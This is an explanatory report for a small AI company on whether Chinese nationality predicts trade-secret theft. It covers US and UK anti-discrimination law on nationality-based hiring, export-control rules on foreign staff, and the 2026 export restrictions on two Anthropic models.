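Selective prosecution distorts the comparison in the other direction, by making Chinese employees look riskier. Nowrasteh points out that the government identifies the spies it looks for. He notes that prosecutors rarely pursued Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, though the government thought it significant. Kim found that people of Chinese descent made up 16 percent of defendants before 2009 and a majority afterwards. Either rapid growth in Chinese espionage or a change in what investigators were looking for could explain that increase.

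Case outcomes suggest that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against Chinese defendants. In Kim's data, 25 percent of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted, or were convicted only of offenses such as lying to investigators, compared with 11 percent of defendants with Western names. Among defendants of Chinese descent whom he classed as US citizens, the figure was 31 percent. Kim reasonably calls defendants with these outcomes possibly innocent rather than innocent, since prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people.

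Those convicted went to prison for longer, an average of 27 months compared with 12. Kim concedes that they may have stolen more valuable secrets, but *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, offers some evidence against that explanation. When the alleged victim was a listed company, its share price reacted much less if the defendant was of Chinese descent. Investors seem not to have thought these thefts unusually serious, though they may have misjudged the damage.

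Doubtful prosecutions are a serious injustice to the people charged, but they explain only a small part of the gap between groups. Kim's figures imply about six defendants a year without Chinese names since 2009, from a technical workforce of roughly ten million. On those figures, Chinese-born workers are nearly fifty times as likely per person to face charges. Counting only defendants convicted of a real offense, in both groups, lowers the ratio to about forty.

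A dataset of prosecutions leaves out most of the trade-secret theft that companies complain about, and the missing cases are probably mainly domestic. Lex Machina, a legal data company, counts more than a thousand trade-secret suits in US federal courts in a typical recent year, while prosecutors charged about 16 people a year under the Economic Espionage Act in the late 2010s. An employer usually sues when an engineer takes files to a local competitor. But an American court can do little to a competitor in China, so the employer has more reason to call the FBI if the files go there.

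A thousand lawsuits a year among ten million technical workers is a rate of 1 in 10,000, more than twice the rate at which prosecutors charge Chinese-born workers. The comparison is crude, because many of these suits concern salespeople and customer lists, and a suit is only an accusation. But a founder who worries about a Chinese engineer and not about that engineer leaving for a rival is probably worrying about the less common event.

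### The case for nationality as a predictor

People who consider Chinese nationality a security risk most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in a common English translation. The article does not exempt citizens who live abroad, so on paper it covers a Chinese engineer with a green card. China does not recognize dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes an American is no longer a Chinese citizen under Chinese law, although any relatives in China still are.

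The law shows what the Chinese government thinks it may demand. It is less useful for predicting what any particular person will do, because it places the same duty on well over a billion people, nearly all of whom will never hear from an intelligence officer. The state could also put pressure on people before the law took effect in 2017, so Article 7 did not create the risk. Nowrasteh found that the yearly number of Chinese-born people caught stealing trade secrets was roughly constant from 2010 to 2019, with no obvious jump after the law took effect, though two years of later data is too little to settle whether it made a difference.

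Pressure on relatives is a stronger reason, because it gives China some way to enforce the duty. CSIS argues that Chinese nationals who work or study in the United States are easier to coerce because many have close family in China or intend to go back. Olsen says agents in the campaign against Chinese fugitives abroad also threatened one target's daughter over social media. No similar case is publicly known at an AI company.

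The rewards offered by state talent programs fit the known thefts better than threats do. Nowrasteh counts more than 200 Chinese recruitment plans. The best known, Thousand Talents, aimed to attract 2,000 experts and had reportedly recruited more than 7,000 by 2017, offering salaries, laboratory space and research money. Tromblay (2025) argues in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that insiders remain the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage partly because of such programs. An engineer who wants to return to China and start a company can gain by bringing an employer's files. Ding applied to such a program, and prosecutors say that one of the three former employees in the strike force's first-year cases did too.

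But recruiting scientists is not a crime, and most people who join a talent program presumably steal nothing. Nowrasteh found only fragmentary evidence that the benefits for returning scientists go towards commercial espionage. The programs do show that a person's plans matter more than their nationality. Among engineers who are Chinese nationals, one who is secretly negotiating for a laboratory in Shanghai is a much greater concern than one who has just bought a house in San Jose.

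Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger is far greater than past cases suggest. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the leading labs were failing to protect their key secrets from the Chinese state and would eventually need intensive vetting, security clearances and strict separation of information. In an interview that year, he said an OpenAI human resources employee had told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. Worrying about a government is not racist, and a company that can't discuss the risk will not manage it well.

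Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his forecast that advanced AI will determine which country dominates the century. If he is right, intelligence services will try much harder to steal it than they ever tried to steal paint formulas or seeds, and historical theft rates will greatly underestimate the risk. That is a reasonable worry for a frontier lab, and the reported rise in approaches to lab employees gives it some support. It applies less to a start-up that adapts open models for insurance companies. His remedy relies on security clearances, which the US government ordinarily grants only to citizens, so it would also restrict foreign staff without mentioning nationality.

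### The case against

The first objection is that the rates are low. Even in the bottom row of the table, 249 of every 250 Chinese-born engineers steal nothing in a given year. An insurer can still use a characteristic that wrongly flags nearly everyone who has it, because insurers work with averages over thousands of policies, but a founder with six engineers is judging individuals and already has better information about each of them than their birthplace.

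Screening by nationality also misses many of the people it is meant to catch. Of the 276 people in the Cato Institute data who spied for China, between a third and two-fifths were born outside China. Sixty-five were born in the United States, and 58 of those were white. Nowrasteh found that four of the first 30 people the Justice Department claimed as China Initiative cases were white Americans, including a retired CIA officer and a retired military intelligence officer.

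Citizenship is a poor screen even among defendants of Chinese descent. Kim found that court documents or press releases identified 44 percent of them as Chinese nationals. He classed 51 percent as US citizens, which is a little too high because he presumed that anyone whose nationality wasn't given was American. Still, a company that refused Chinese nationals would have hired perhaps half of these people. Most of the citizens were probably born in China and naturalized later, so screening by birthplace would have excluded more of them, but refusing American citizens because of where they were born is even harder to defend legally.

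The researchers largely agree about ethnicity, and none of their datasets supports suspicion of Chinese Americans. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese espionage, disputes Kim's method at length, but he still concludes in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US* that the key variable is nationality, not ethnicity. Nowrasteh found only five native-born Americans of Chinese ethnicity on his whole list, slightly fewer than their share of the population would predict.

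An intelligence service that learns that a company employs no Chinese nationals can approach an American with debts, a contractor or a cleaner, or it can try hacking. How much this weakens a nationality rule depends on the kind of thief. A state that wants a particular secret will look for another recruit, though the replacement may cost more and be more likely to report the approach. Someone who steals to start a business has no recruiter, so if the company never hires that person, nobody sends a substitute. The ability to switch recruits therefore weakens a nationality rule most against state espionage, the threat such rules are meant to stop. It weakens the rule least against ordinary theft, and most of the defendants in Kim's data faced no charge of helping a government.

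### High relative risk, low absolute risk

Much of the public argument confuses relative risk, which compares one group with another, with absolute risk, which is the chance that a theft happens at all. In the prosecution data, the relative risk for Chinese-born workers is high, at tens of times the rate for other workers. Selective enforcement inflates that figure by an unknown amount, but it could explain the whole gap only if investigators overlooked nearly all the comparable crimes that other people commit. The absolute risk is low. At the middle estimate, a company with 100 Chinese-born engineers would expect one theft every 25 years.

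Supporters of a ban tend to quote the first measure, and opponents the second. A founder needs both, plus the share of the company's total theft risk that comes from the group in question. If prosecutions captured all theft, the example company's six Chinese nationals would account for more than nine-tenths of its risk, and refusing to employ them would look very effective.

Including ordinary theft by people who move to rivals changes the estimate. If everyone, whatever their nationality, has the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of stealing suggested by the civil suits, and Chinese nationals have the additional 1 in 25,000 chance suggested by the prosecutions, the six account for a little over a third of the risk, not much more than their 30 percent share of the engineers. If the kind of theft that prosecutors pursue is ten times as common as the charges suggest, and the civil suits capture all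 other theft, their share of the risk rises to about two-thirds.

So the data do not show how much of a company's risk a nationality rule would remove. That depends on how much espionage goes undetected compared with how much ordinary theft does, and nobody has measured either.

A stolen model that reaches the Chinese military is worse for the United States than one that reaches a competitor in Palo Alto, but the competitor may do more harm to a company of thirty because it sells to the same customers. A founder who adopts the government's ranking of threats without checking it against the company's own risks may do too little to prevent theft by competitors.

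## What employment law lets a company ask and refuse

American law mostly forbids employers from basing hiring decisions on a belief that Chinese nationals are more likely to steal. Employers have to judge each applicant individually, and the exceptions for national security are narrower than many people assume. What a company may do depends on its size, the state it operates in and each applicant's immigration status.

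### Which laws apply to a small company

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on national origin, which includes a person's birthplace, ancestry and accent. It applies to companies that have had 15 or more employees for at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. It covers pay and assignments as well as hiring and firing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it.

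A second federal law, the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), forbids employers with four or more employees to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of national origin or citizenship status. The Justice Department investigates all citizenship complaints under this law, as well as national origin complaints against employers with four to 14 employees. The EEOC handles national origin complaints against larger employers.

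Section 1324b protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green card holders from citizenship discrimination. It doesn't protect engineers on H-1B visas or student work permission. Green card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years with a green card. Everyone with permission to work is still protected from national origin discrimination.

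California's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to companies with five or more employees and forbids discrimination by race, ancestry and national origin. State regulations also forbid discrimination by immigration status unless the employer can show that federal immigration law requires it. These regulations give H-1B engineers in California a protection they don't have under section 1324b.

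An older federal law, usually called section 1981, applies to employers of any size. Congress passed it after the Civil War to give everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens, and employment is a contract. It prohibits discrimination based on race and ethnicity, and the federal appeals court for the western states has read it to cover citizenship too.

| Law | Smallest employer covered | Forbidden grounds | Who brings cases |
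|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | 15 employees | National origin, race | EEOC, workers |
| Section 1324b, national origin | 4 employees (Title VII takes over at 15) | National origin | Justice Department, workers |
| Section 1324b, citizenship | 4 employees | Citizenship status, for protected groups only | Justice Department, workers |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | 5 employees | National origin, ancestry, race, immigration status | California Civil Rights Department, workers |
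| Section 1981 | 1 employee | Race, ethnicity and, in some courts, citizenship | Workers |

The amount a company could owe also depends on the law it breaks. For a first violation, section 1324b sets a penalty of $250 to $2,000 for each person the employer discriminated against, and adjustments for inflation have more than doubled those amounts. A company that turned away 50 protected applicants could owe over $200,000, plus back pay. Under Title VII, a company with 15 to 100 employees pays each worker at most $50,000 in damages on top of back pay. The California act has no such cap, so a small company there could owe more under state law.

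### The national security exception

Title VII has a national security exception that lets an employer turn away someone who doesn't meet a security requirement for the job. The requirement has to come from a program under a federal statute or presidential executive order, so a company can't create its own.

The EEOC (2004) sent an informal letter to a business that handled passport applications, after the State Department had told the business that only US citizens could do the work. EEOC staff wrote that a citizenship rule that discriminated by national origin would not violate Title VII if a federal statute or executive order imposed it for national security. They did not say that a letter from an agency was enough. A founder whose only basis for such a rule is news reports of espionage has a much weaker case than that business did.

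Title VII also has an exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular national origin, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship requirements* (2014) requires it to be "strictly construed". Engineering jobs seem unlikely to qualify. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016) treats hiring to suit a customer's bias as discrimination, and the same reasoning applies when a start-up avoids hiring Chinese staff at an investor's request. The guidance was still in effect in November 2025, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*.

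Section 1324b has a somewhat wider exception. An employer may discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the Attorney General finds it essential for doing business with a government agency. California's act has an exception for federal and state security regulations. Under all three laws, the government has to set the requirement.

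A company can still set its own strict security rules, such as forbidding secret second jobs or limiting who can copy model weights, and dismiss people who break them, provided the rules apply to everyone in the same role.

### "No Chinese nationals" and "US citizens only"

The main precedent on citizens-only hiring is *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing*, a 1973 Supreme Court case about a Mexican citizen with a green card whom a Texas clothing company refused to hire. The company hired only US citizens, but most of its workers at that site were Mexican Americans. The court decided that Title VII forbids discrimination by citizenship only when its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

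A court would very likely find national origin discrimination if an employer refused Chinese nationals but hired Canadians and Germans, because it would be singling out one country and nearly everyone with Chinese nationality has Chinese origins. The employer might try the same defense as Farah by pointing to the Chinese Americans on its staff, but Farah turned away citizens of every foreign country. Refusing US citizens born in China would be even harder to defend, because the employer could not claim to be choosing by citizenship.

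A "US citizens only" rule is more likely to survive a challenge under Title VII, but it violates section 1324b unless an exception applies, because it excludes green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum. Employers may prefer a citizen when two candidates are equally qualified, but two engineers rarely are, and a company that repeatedly claims they were will have trouble justifying it.

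A company can usually refuse to sponsor visas without breaking federal law, as long as it refuses everyone. This policy excludes many Chinese nationals, along with engineers from India, France and Brazil. It isn't a good security measure, because it would not have excluded Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had a green card. In California it also carries some risk under the state's immigration status rule and section 1981, particularly if the company turns away people who already have permission to work and don't yet need a sponsor.

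### What a company may ask, and when

At the application stage, an employer can ask all applicants whether they have permission to work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship now or later. It should not ask where they were born, which passport they hold or where their parents live. Federal law does not ban every such question, but a rejected applicant can use one as evidence of discrimination. California law forbids questions that express a preference about national origin and are unrelated to the job.

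If a job involves export-controlled technology, the employer may also need to ask whether the applicant is a "US person", the legal term for anyone who is not a foreign person. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to ask only people whose jobs involve controlled items, and to tell them why. It also warns against suggesting that only citizens qualify.

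Employers must complete Form I-9 for each new hire to confirm the person's identity and permission to work. The employee chooses which documents to show from an official list. A green card holder can present a driver's license and an unrestricted Social Security card, neither of which shows citizenship, and the employer must accept them if they look genuine. A company can therefore employ someone for years without learning their nationality. It usually knows the nationality of its H-1B engineers, because it filed their visa petitions.

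Employers get into trouble when they combine the I-9 with the export check to save time, because the person then has to prove their immigration status to start work and can no longer choose which documents to show. Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying with US Export Control Laws* (2023) also recommends separating the two checks. The Justice Department adds that the records should be kept in separate files, with no notes about export rules on the I-9. This takes some discipline at a company of thirty, where one person probably does all the paperwork on the same morning.

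During employment, the company must recheck work permission that expires, but not a green card. It can ask all its engineers about outside jobs, stakes in competitors and money from foreign governments. These questions would have covered Linwei Ding's start-up and his application to a talent program, though he might have lied. Asking them only of engineers with Chinese names would be evidence of discrimination.

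### Employers who misread the export rules

Export rules restrict who may see certain technology without a license, but they don't govern whom companies may hire. Several employers have paid penalties for treating them as hiring rules.

In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties after the Justice Department found that, until at least September 2021, it had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. For almost two years the company had also combined its export-control check with its check on permission to work, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from new employees who weren't citizens. General Motors had to separate the checks, train its staff and accept government monitoring. The passport requirement had no security value, since green card holders can see controlled technology without a license.

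Smaller cases involved hiring only citizens. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it limited a document review project to US citizens because it mistakenly believed arms export rules required this. The next year, Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 over at least 25 job advertisements with unlawful citizenship limits. In a settlement with Latitude, the Justice Department said the company's conduct had deterred green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and that it had failed to advance some who did.

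These penalties are small for large companies, and none of the cases concerned a start-up building AI models. But the mistakes are easy to make, and Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) noted that the department was still investigating companies that misread their duties in this way.

The largest of these cases ended without a penalty. In 2023 the department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying. Elon Musk had claimed that export rules barred the company from hiring anyone except citizens and green card holders, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations*. A federal court in Texas paused the case because SpaceX argued that the judges who hear such complaints hold office unconstitutionally. In February 2025 the department moved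 to drop it permanently, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). The department's decision did not change the law on refugees, and other employers can't count on the same treatment.

### Enforcement since 2025

The Trump administration has used section 1324b mainly against employers that favor foreign workers over Americans. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary, Statsig, agreed to pay $1.2 million in penalties and $2 million into a fund for back pay. The total of $3.2 million is nearly nine times what General Motors paid.

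The case concerned jobs in which OpenAI wanted to sponsor foreign workers for green cards. To do so, an employer usually has to advertise the job and show that no qualified US worker is available, even if a visa holder already does the job well. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI kept these jobs off its public careers site, required applications by mail and advertised on late-night radio. The case involved fewer than ten positions, so the settlement cost more than $320,000 per position. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, OpenAI denies the findings.

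The department had reached 15 such settlements in a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026). In October 2026 the Labor Department also stopped processing green card applications from eight large technology companies under investigation for fraud or misuse of immigration programs. If it did the same to a small company, engineers who had waited years for a green card might look for another employer.

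Employers can also get into legal trouble through the people or software they use to hire. Bensen (2026) reported in *Recruiter for Mountain View company sued over alleged discrimination against American worker* that the EEOC had sued a recruiting agency for allegedly failing to refer an American applicant and suggesting that only non-Americans should apply. Employers are also responsible for job postings written by AI. One company settled with the Justice Department after an AI tool wrote advertisements that limited jobs to people with certain visas.

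Excluding foreigners is still legally risky for a company, even if the federal government now seems less concerned about it. Section 1324b still protects green card holders and refugees. Workers can take a complaint to a judge themselves if the Justice Department does not act within 120 days, and California enforces its own law. A later administration could also return to the earlier priorities, although section 1324b complaints must be filed within 180 days of the alleged discrimination.

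### California's law on background reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must first tell the person in writing what the investigation will cover and get written permission. The person can ask for a copy of the report. An employer that breaks these rules may owe the person at least $10,000, even if the mistake caused little harm.

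Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded an organization that helps companies counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override the act for technology companies. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that the act prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A report might name someone who gave information in confidence, or reveal how investigators spotted a hidden tie to a foreign government, which would show a real agent what to hide next time.

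The concern is reasonable, but the act does not ban these checks. It makes an exception for investigations of suspected wrongdoing, so a company that finds an engineer copying files at night can hire an investigator without the engineer's permission. Overriding the act would not fully solve Lyons's problem, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notice and consent, and an employer must give applicants a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it. Congress would have to change both laws to let private companies reject applicants based on secret reports.

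The best reason to keep the applicant's right to a copy of the report is that reports are sometimes wrong. Many Chinese people share the same few surnames, and different names can look identical in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator can easily mistake someone else's military research for the applicant's. The applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake. Since very few engineers steal, even a fairly accurate check will flag mostly innocent people.

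Lyons's own testimony supports this argument. Lyons says that researchers who join talent programs often don't know the sponsor works for the Chinese government, and that Chinese nationals are often the system's first victims. An applicant in that position could explain what happened, but only if someone shows them the allegation.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a compromise in which Congress could override the state's procedures only for certain sensitive AI jobs, and federal agencies could keep secret information themselves and give companies a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources better than giving secret files to private employers. But an applicant could still lose a job because of an undisclosed error, so the government would need to offer an appeal. The proposal is also designed for frontier labs, and a company of thirty people would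 probably wait a long time for federal help. In the meantime, it can give the notice, get the signature and rely only on findings it would be willing to show the applicant.

### The six engineers at the example company

With 30 employees, the example company is large enough for every law in the table. Suppose that it is in California and that no government rule or contract limits who may do the work. The likely legal result of each policy for its six Chinese engineers would be as follows:

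| Engineers | "No Chinese nationals" | "US citizens only" | "No visa sponsorship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with green cards | Violates Title VII and California law | Violates section 1324b, unless they waited too long to apply for citizenship | Does not affect them |
| Three on H-1B visas | Violates Title VII and California law | Allowed by section 1324b; open to challenge under section 1981 and California law | Usually lawful under federal law if it applies to all nationalities |
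| One with student work permission | Violates Title VII and California law | Allowed by section 1324b; open to challenge under section 1981 and California law | Usually lawful later, when the engineer needs a sponsor |

Title VII would stop the founders from keeping all six but taking away their access to model weights because of where they come from. Section 1324b would not, because it covers hiring and firing but not assignments. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* that workers can challenge a transfer that leaves them somewhat worse off, even if the harm is not significant. An engineer who can no longer work on the main model has a good argument that they are worse off. If the founders instead limit access to the four people whose jobs require it, some of the six may still lose access, but for a reason unrelated to where they come from.

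The founders could also stop sponsoring visas altogether. The three H-1B engineers would then have to leave when their visas ran out, and the graduate would have to leave later. If the founders refused to renew only the Chinese engineers' visas and renewed an Indian colleague's, they would be discriminating by national origin. If they decide to sponsor the three for green cards, they should advertise those jobs the way they advertise any other, or they risk the same kind of case as OpenAI.

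### How the United Kingdom differs

Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to employers of every size and includes nationality in its definition of race. A hiring rule of "no Chinese nationals" or "British citizens only" is therefore direct discrimination, and the American distinction between national origin and citizenship matters much less in Britain. Tribunals can award unlimited compensation for discrimination.

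The British national security exception is broader in that it permits anything proportionate for safeguarding national security and does not require a government security program. A private company could in principle rely on it, but would have to show that excluding the person was proportionate. That would be difficult if limiting the person's access to the weights would have protected the weights just as well.

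British employers must check that new staff have the right to work, and official guidance advises checking everyone in the same way. Applicants can also ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including most of what a background check found. The company usually has a month to reply and can withhold material where national security requires it. A similar exemption would answer part of Lyons's objection to the California act.

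## When export rules and government customers restrict foreign staff

Employment law lets a company restrict foreign staff when the government requires it to. For an AI company, that requirement usually comes from export law or a government contract. Most small AI companies have little technology that export law controls, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed two AI models under export controls in a single evening.

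### How the deemed-export rule works

If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa in its San Francisco office, the law treats that as an export to China, just as if the company had emailed them to an engineer in Shanghai. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The destination is the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer from Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

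The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial technology, including technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

An employer first has to find out whether the technology is controlled. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and each entry shows which countries an item can't be exported to without a license. Information about an item is controlled if people need it to develop, produce or use that item. The list covers some technology for chips, encryption and cybersecurity, but not ordinary training code for a customer service chatbot. Published software is exempt, so anyone may work on an open-weight model, but the exemption doesn't cover improvements that a company keeps secret.

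Next, the employer determines whether the employee is a foreign person. A green card holder, for example, is not, so the company needs no export license.

For the export rules to apply, the work must also release the technology to the employee, which means revealing it. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item doesn't necessarily count as a release, and neither does being able to open a file. So an engineer who has access to a folder of controlled designs but never opens it hasn't received the technology. The company may have to prove this, which will be hard if it doesn't record who opens which files.

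If the work releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the employer checks whether it needs a license or can use an exception. Some exceptions cover people from partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. American companies can, however, share most encryption technology with their own foreign employees for internal work. If no exception applies, the company has to apply for a license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. They may approve the application on the condition that the company adopts certain safeguards.

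While the application is pending, the employee can do other work but must not have access to the controlled technology. The regulations give officials 90 days to decide the case or escalate it, not counting time spent waiting for more information. A large company can move an engineer to another project for those months, but a small company may have only one project.

Employers can't put these questions off, because the H-1B petition form requires them to certify whether the engineer will need an export license. The example company has already certified this three times, perhaps without anyone checking. A willful violation of export rules can lead to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and even an honest mistake can cost more than $300,000.

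### Stricter rules for military technology

The State Department administers a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for weapons, other military equipment, and technical data such as the drawings and test results for a missile. These rules are much stricter for Chinese nationals than the commercial export rules are.

| | Commercial rules (EAR) | Arms rules (ITAR) |
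|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Commercial technology, including some with military uses | Military equipment and its technical data |
| Who administers them | Commerce Department | State Department |
| Which nationality counts | The most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship the person has ever held, and any current permanent residency |
| License for a Chinese national | Needed for many listed items; officials can approve it | Policy of denial |

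Under a policy of denial, officials expect to refuse applications, so a small company has little reason to pay for one. The policy also affects the engineer from Shanghai who became Canadian, because the arms rules still count the earlier Chinese citizenship. A US green card would take either engineer outside both sets of rules.

AI models complicate this because they can produce controlled information on request. An engineer who tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon might receive technical data nobody at the company has ever seen. Just Security notes that a lab can't always know in advance whether an answer will fall under the commercial rules or the arms rules. It suggests keeping Chinese nationals off tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not off the model altogether. This restriction would affect a start-up that sells safety testing, and may run such tests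 every day, more than one that adapts models for insurers and may never run them.

### Technology control plans

A technology control plan is a written procedure that says who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements, which a company of thirty could cover in a few pages:

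| Element | What a company of thirty could do |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A founder signs the plan and has the authority to stop work that breaks it |
| Physical security | Staff open controlled drawings only in a room that locks |
| Information security | The company keeps controlled files in a separate repository with a short access list |
| Personnel screening | The company confirms the export status of people on the project and checks their names against government lists of restricted parties |
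| Training | Everyone on the project learns what they may not show or describe to colleagues |
| Self-evaluation | Someone outside the project regularly compares the access list with the record of who opened the files |

The plan keeps people who have no license away from the controlled technology and gives officials a reason to approve those who apply, but it doesn't replace a license. A company with no controlled technology doesn't need a plan. If it has one controlled project, the plan only has to cover that project, although conversation between staff is hard to control in a small company.

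### The rules at the example company

At the company of thirty, the deemed-export rule covers only four of the six Chinese engineers, because the other two have green cards. The company's models answer questions for business customers, and nothing on the control list matches the code or the weights, so all six can continue their present work without a license. The founders should record how they reached that conclusion and review it when they take on a new kind of customer.

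Suppose a maker of chip-production equipment then hires the company to train a model on private design files that are on the control list. The two green card holders can start immediately. The company needs a license for each of the other four, and might need one for an Indian or Brazilian colleague on a visa. If someone puts the files in the shared repository, where this company keeps everything, the company makes an unlicensed export to China as soon as one of the four opens them.

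If a defense contractor instead wanted a model trained on sonar designs, the arms rules would apply and the State Department would almost certainly refuse to approve any of the four. The founders could still take the contract by giving it to a separate group of engineers, but they would have to decide whether it was worth dividing a team of twenty.

### How access to a model became an export

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that invited AI companies to show the government their new models before release. *The Information* reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from using frontier models. According to Just Security, industry objections kept this proposal out of the order.

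Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed much the same restriction on Anthropic. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote "foreign national" in its statement, but the letter used the narrower definition in export law, so it did not cover employees with green cards.

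Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers. It also cut off its own foreign staff.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought that the flaws it exposed were minor and that other public models could also find them.

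Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it needs a license for something the general rules may allow. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters the year before to restrict some of Nvidia's sales to China. Using one for access to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS doesn't already have it.

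Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The argument is reasonable for customers, who never see the model's weights or code when they type a question into Claude. It is weaker for engineers, because most engineers at a small company can open the weights, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably is a release. If a small developer received a similar letter, a court might rule for its customers and still let the government bar its foreign engineers from accessing the model.

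On June 26 Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 by exempting a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's foreign staff had been unable to work with Mythos 5 for two weeks and with Fable 5 for eighteen days.

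Anthropic could withstand this because it had other models to sell, and by the Monday after the letter its senior technical staff were meeting officials in Washington. A start-up with one model would have had no product for eighteen days and probably nobody in Washington who could ask for an exemption.

### The rules since June

The government can still send another letter. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler expected more rules on frontier models. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

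Companies still have little guidance on what would trigger a letter. Four members of Congress, from both parties, used the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) to ask Lutnick what the criteria were, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether a general rule would follow. Kessler's answers in July did not settle how a developer could tell in advance whether its own model was at risk.

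The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), dealt mainly with chips and took effect on November 19. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule had added an entry for some model weights to the control list, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this entry is no longer on the list.

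As of early December 2026, the control list has no entry for model weights. A small company doesn't need a license for its Chinese engineers to train its own models, unless the work involves other controlled technology or the company receives a letter of its own. Mayer Brown thinks the June letter may have been aimed only at models that can find and exploit software flaws. If so, a start-up that sells automated hacking tests is at greater risk than one that sells a writing assistant. But the firm warns that, on a broader reading, the government could require licenses for foreign employees who merely develop or maintain AI systems.

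### Government help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, took a friendlier approach to the same problem. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint security tests and "assisting with personnel vetting". An intelligence agency may know that a laboratory is a front for the Chinese military, which a private background check would probably miss.

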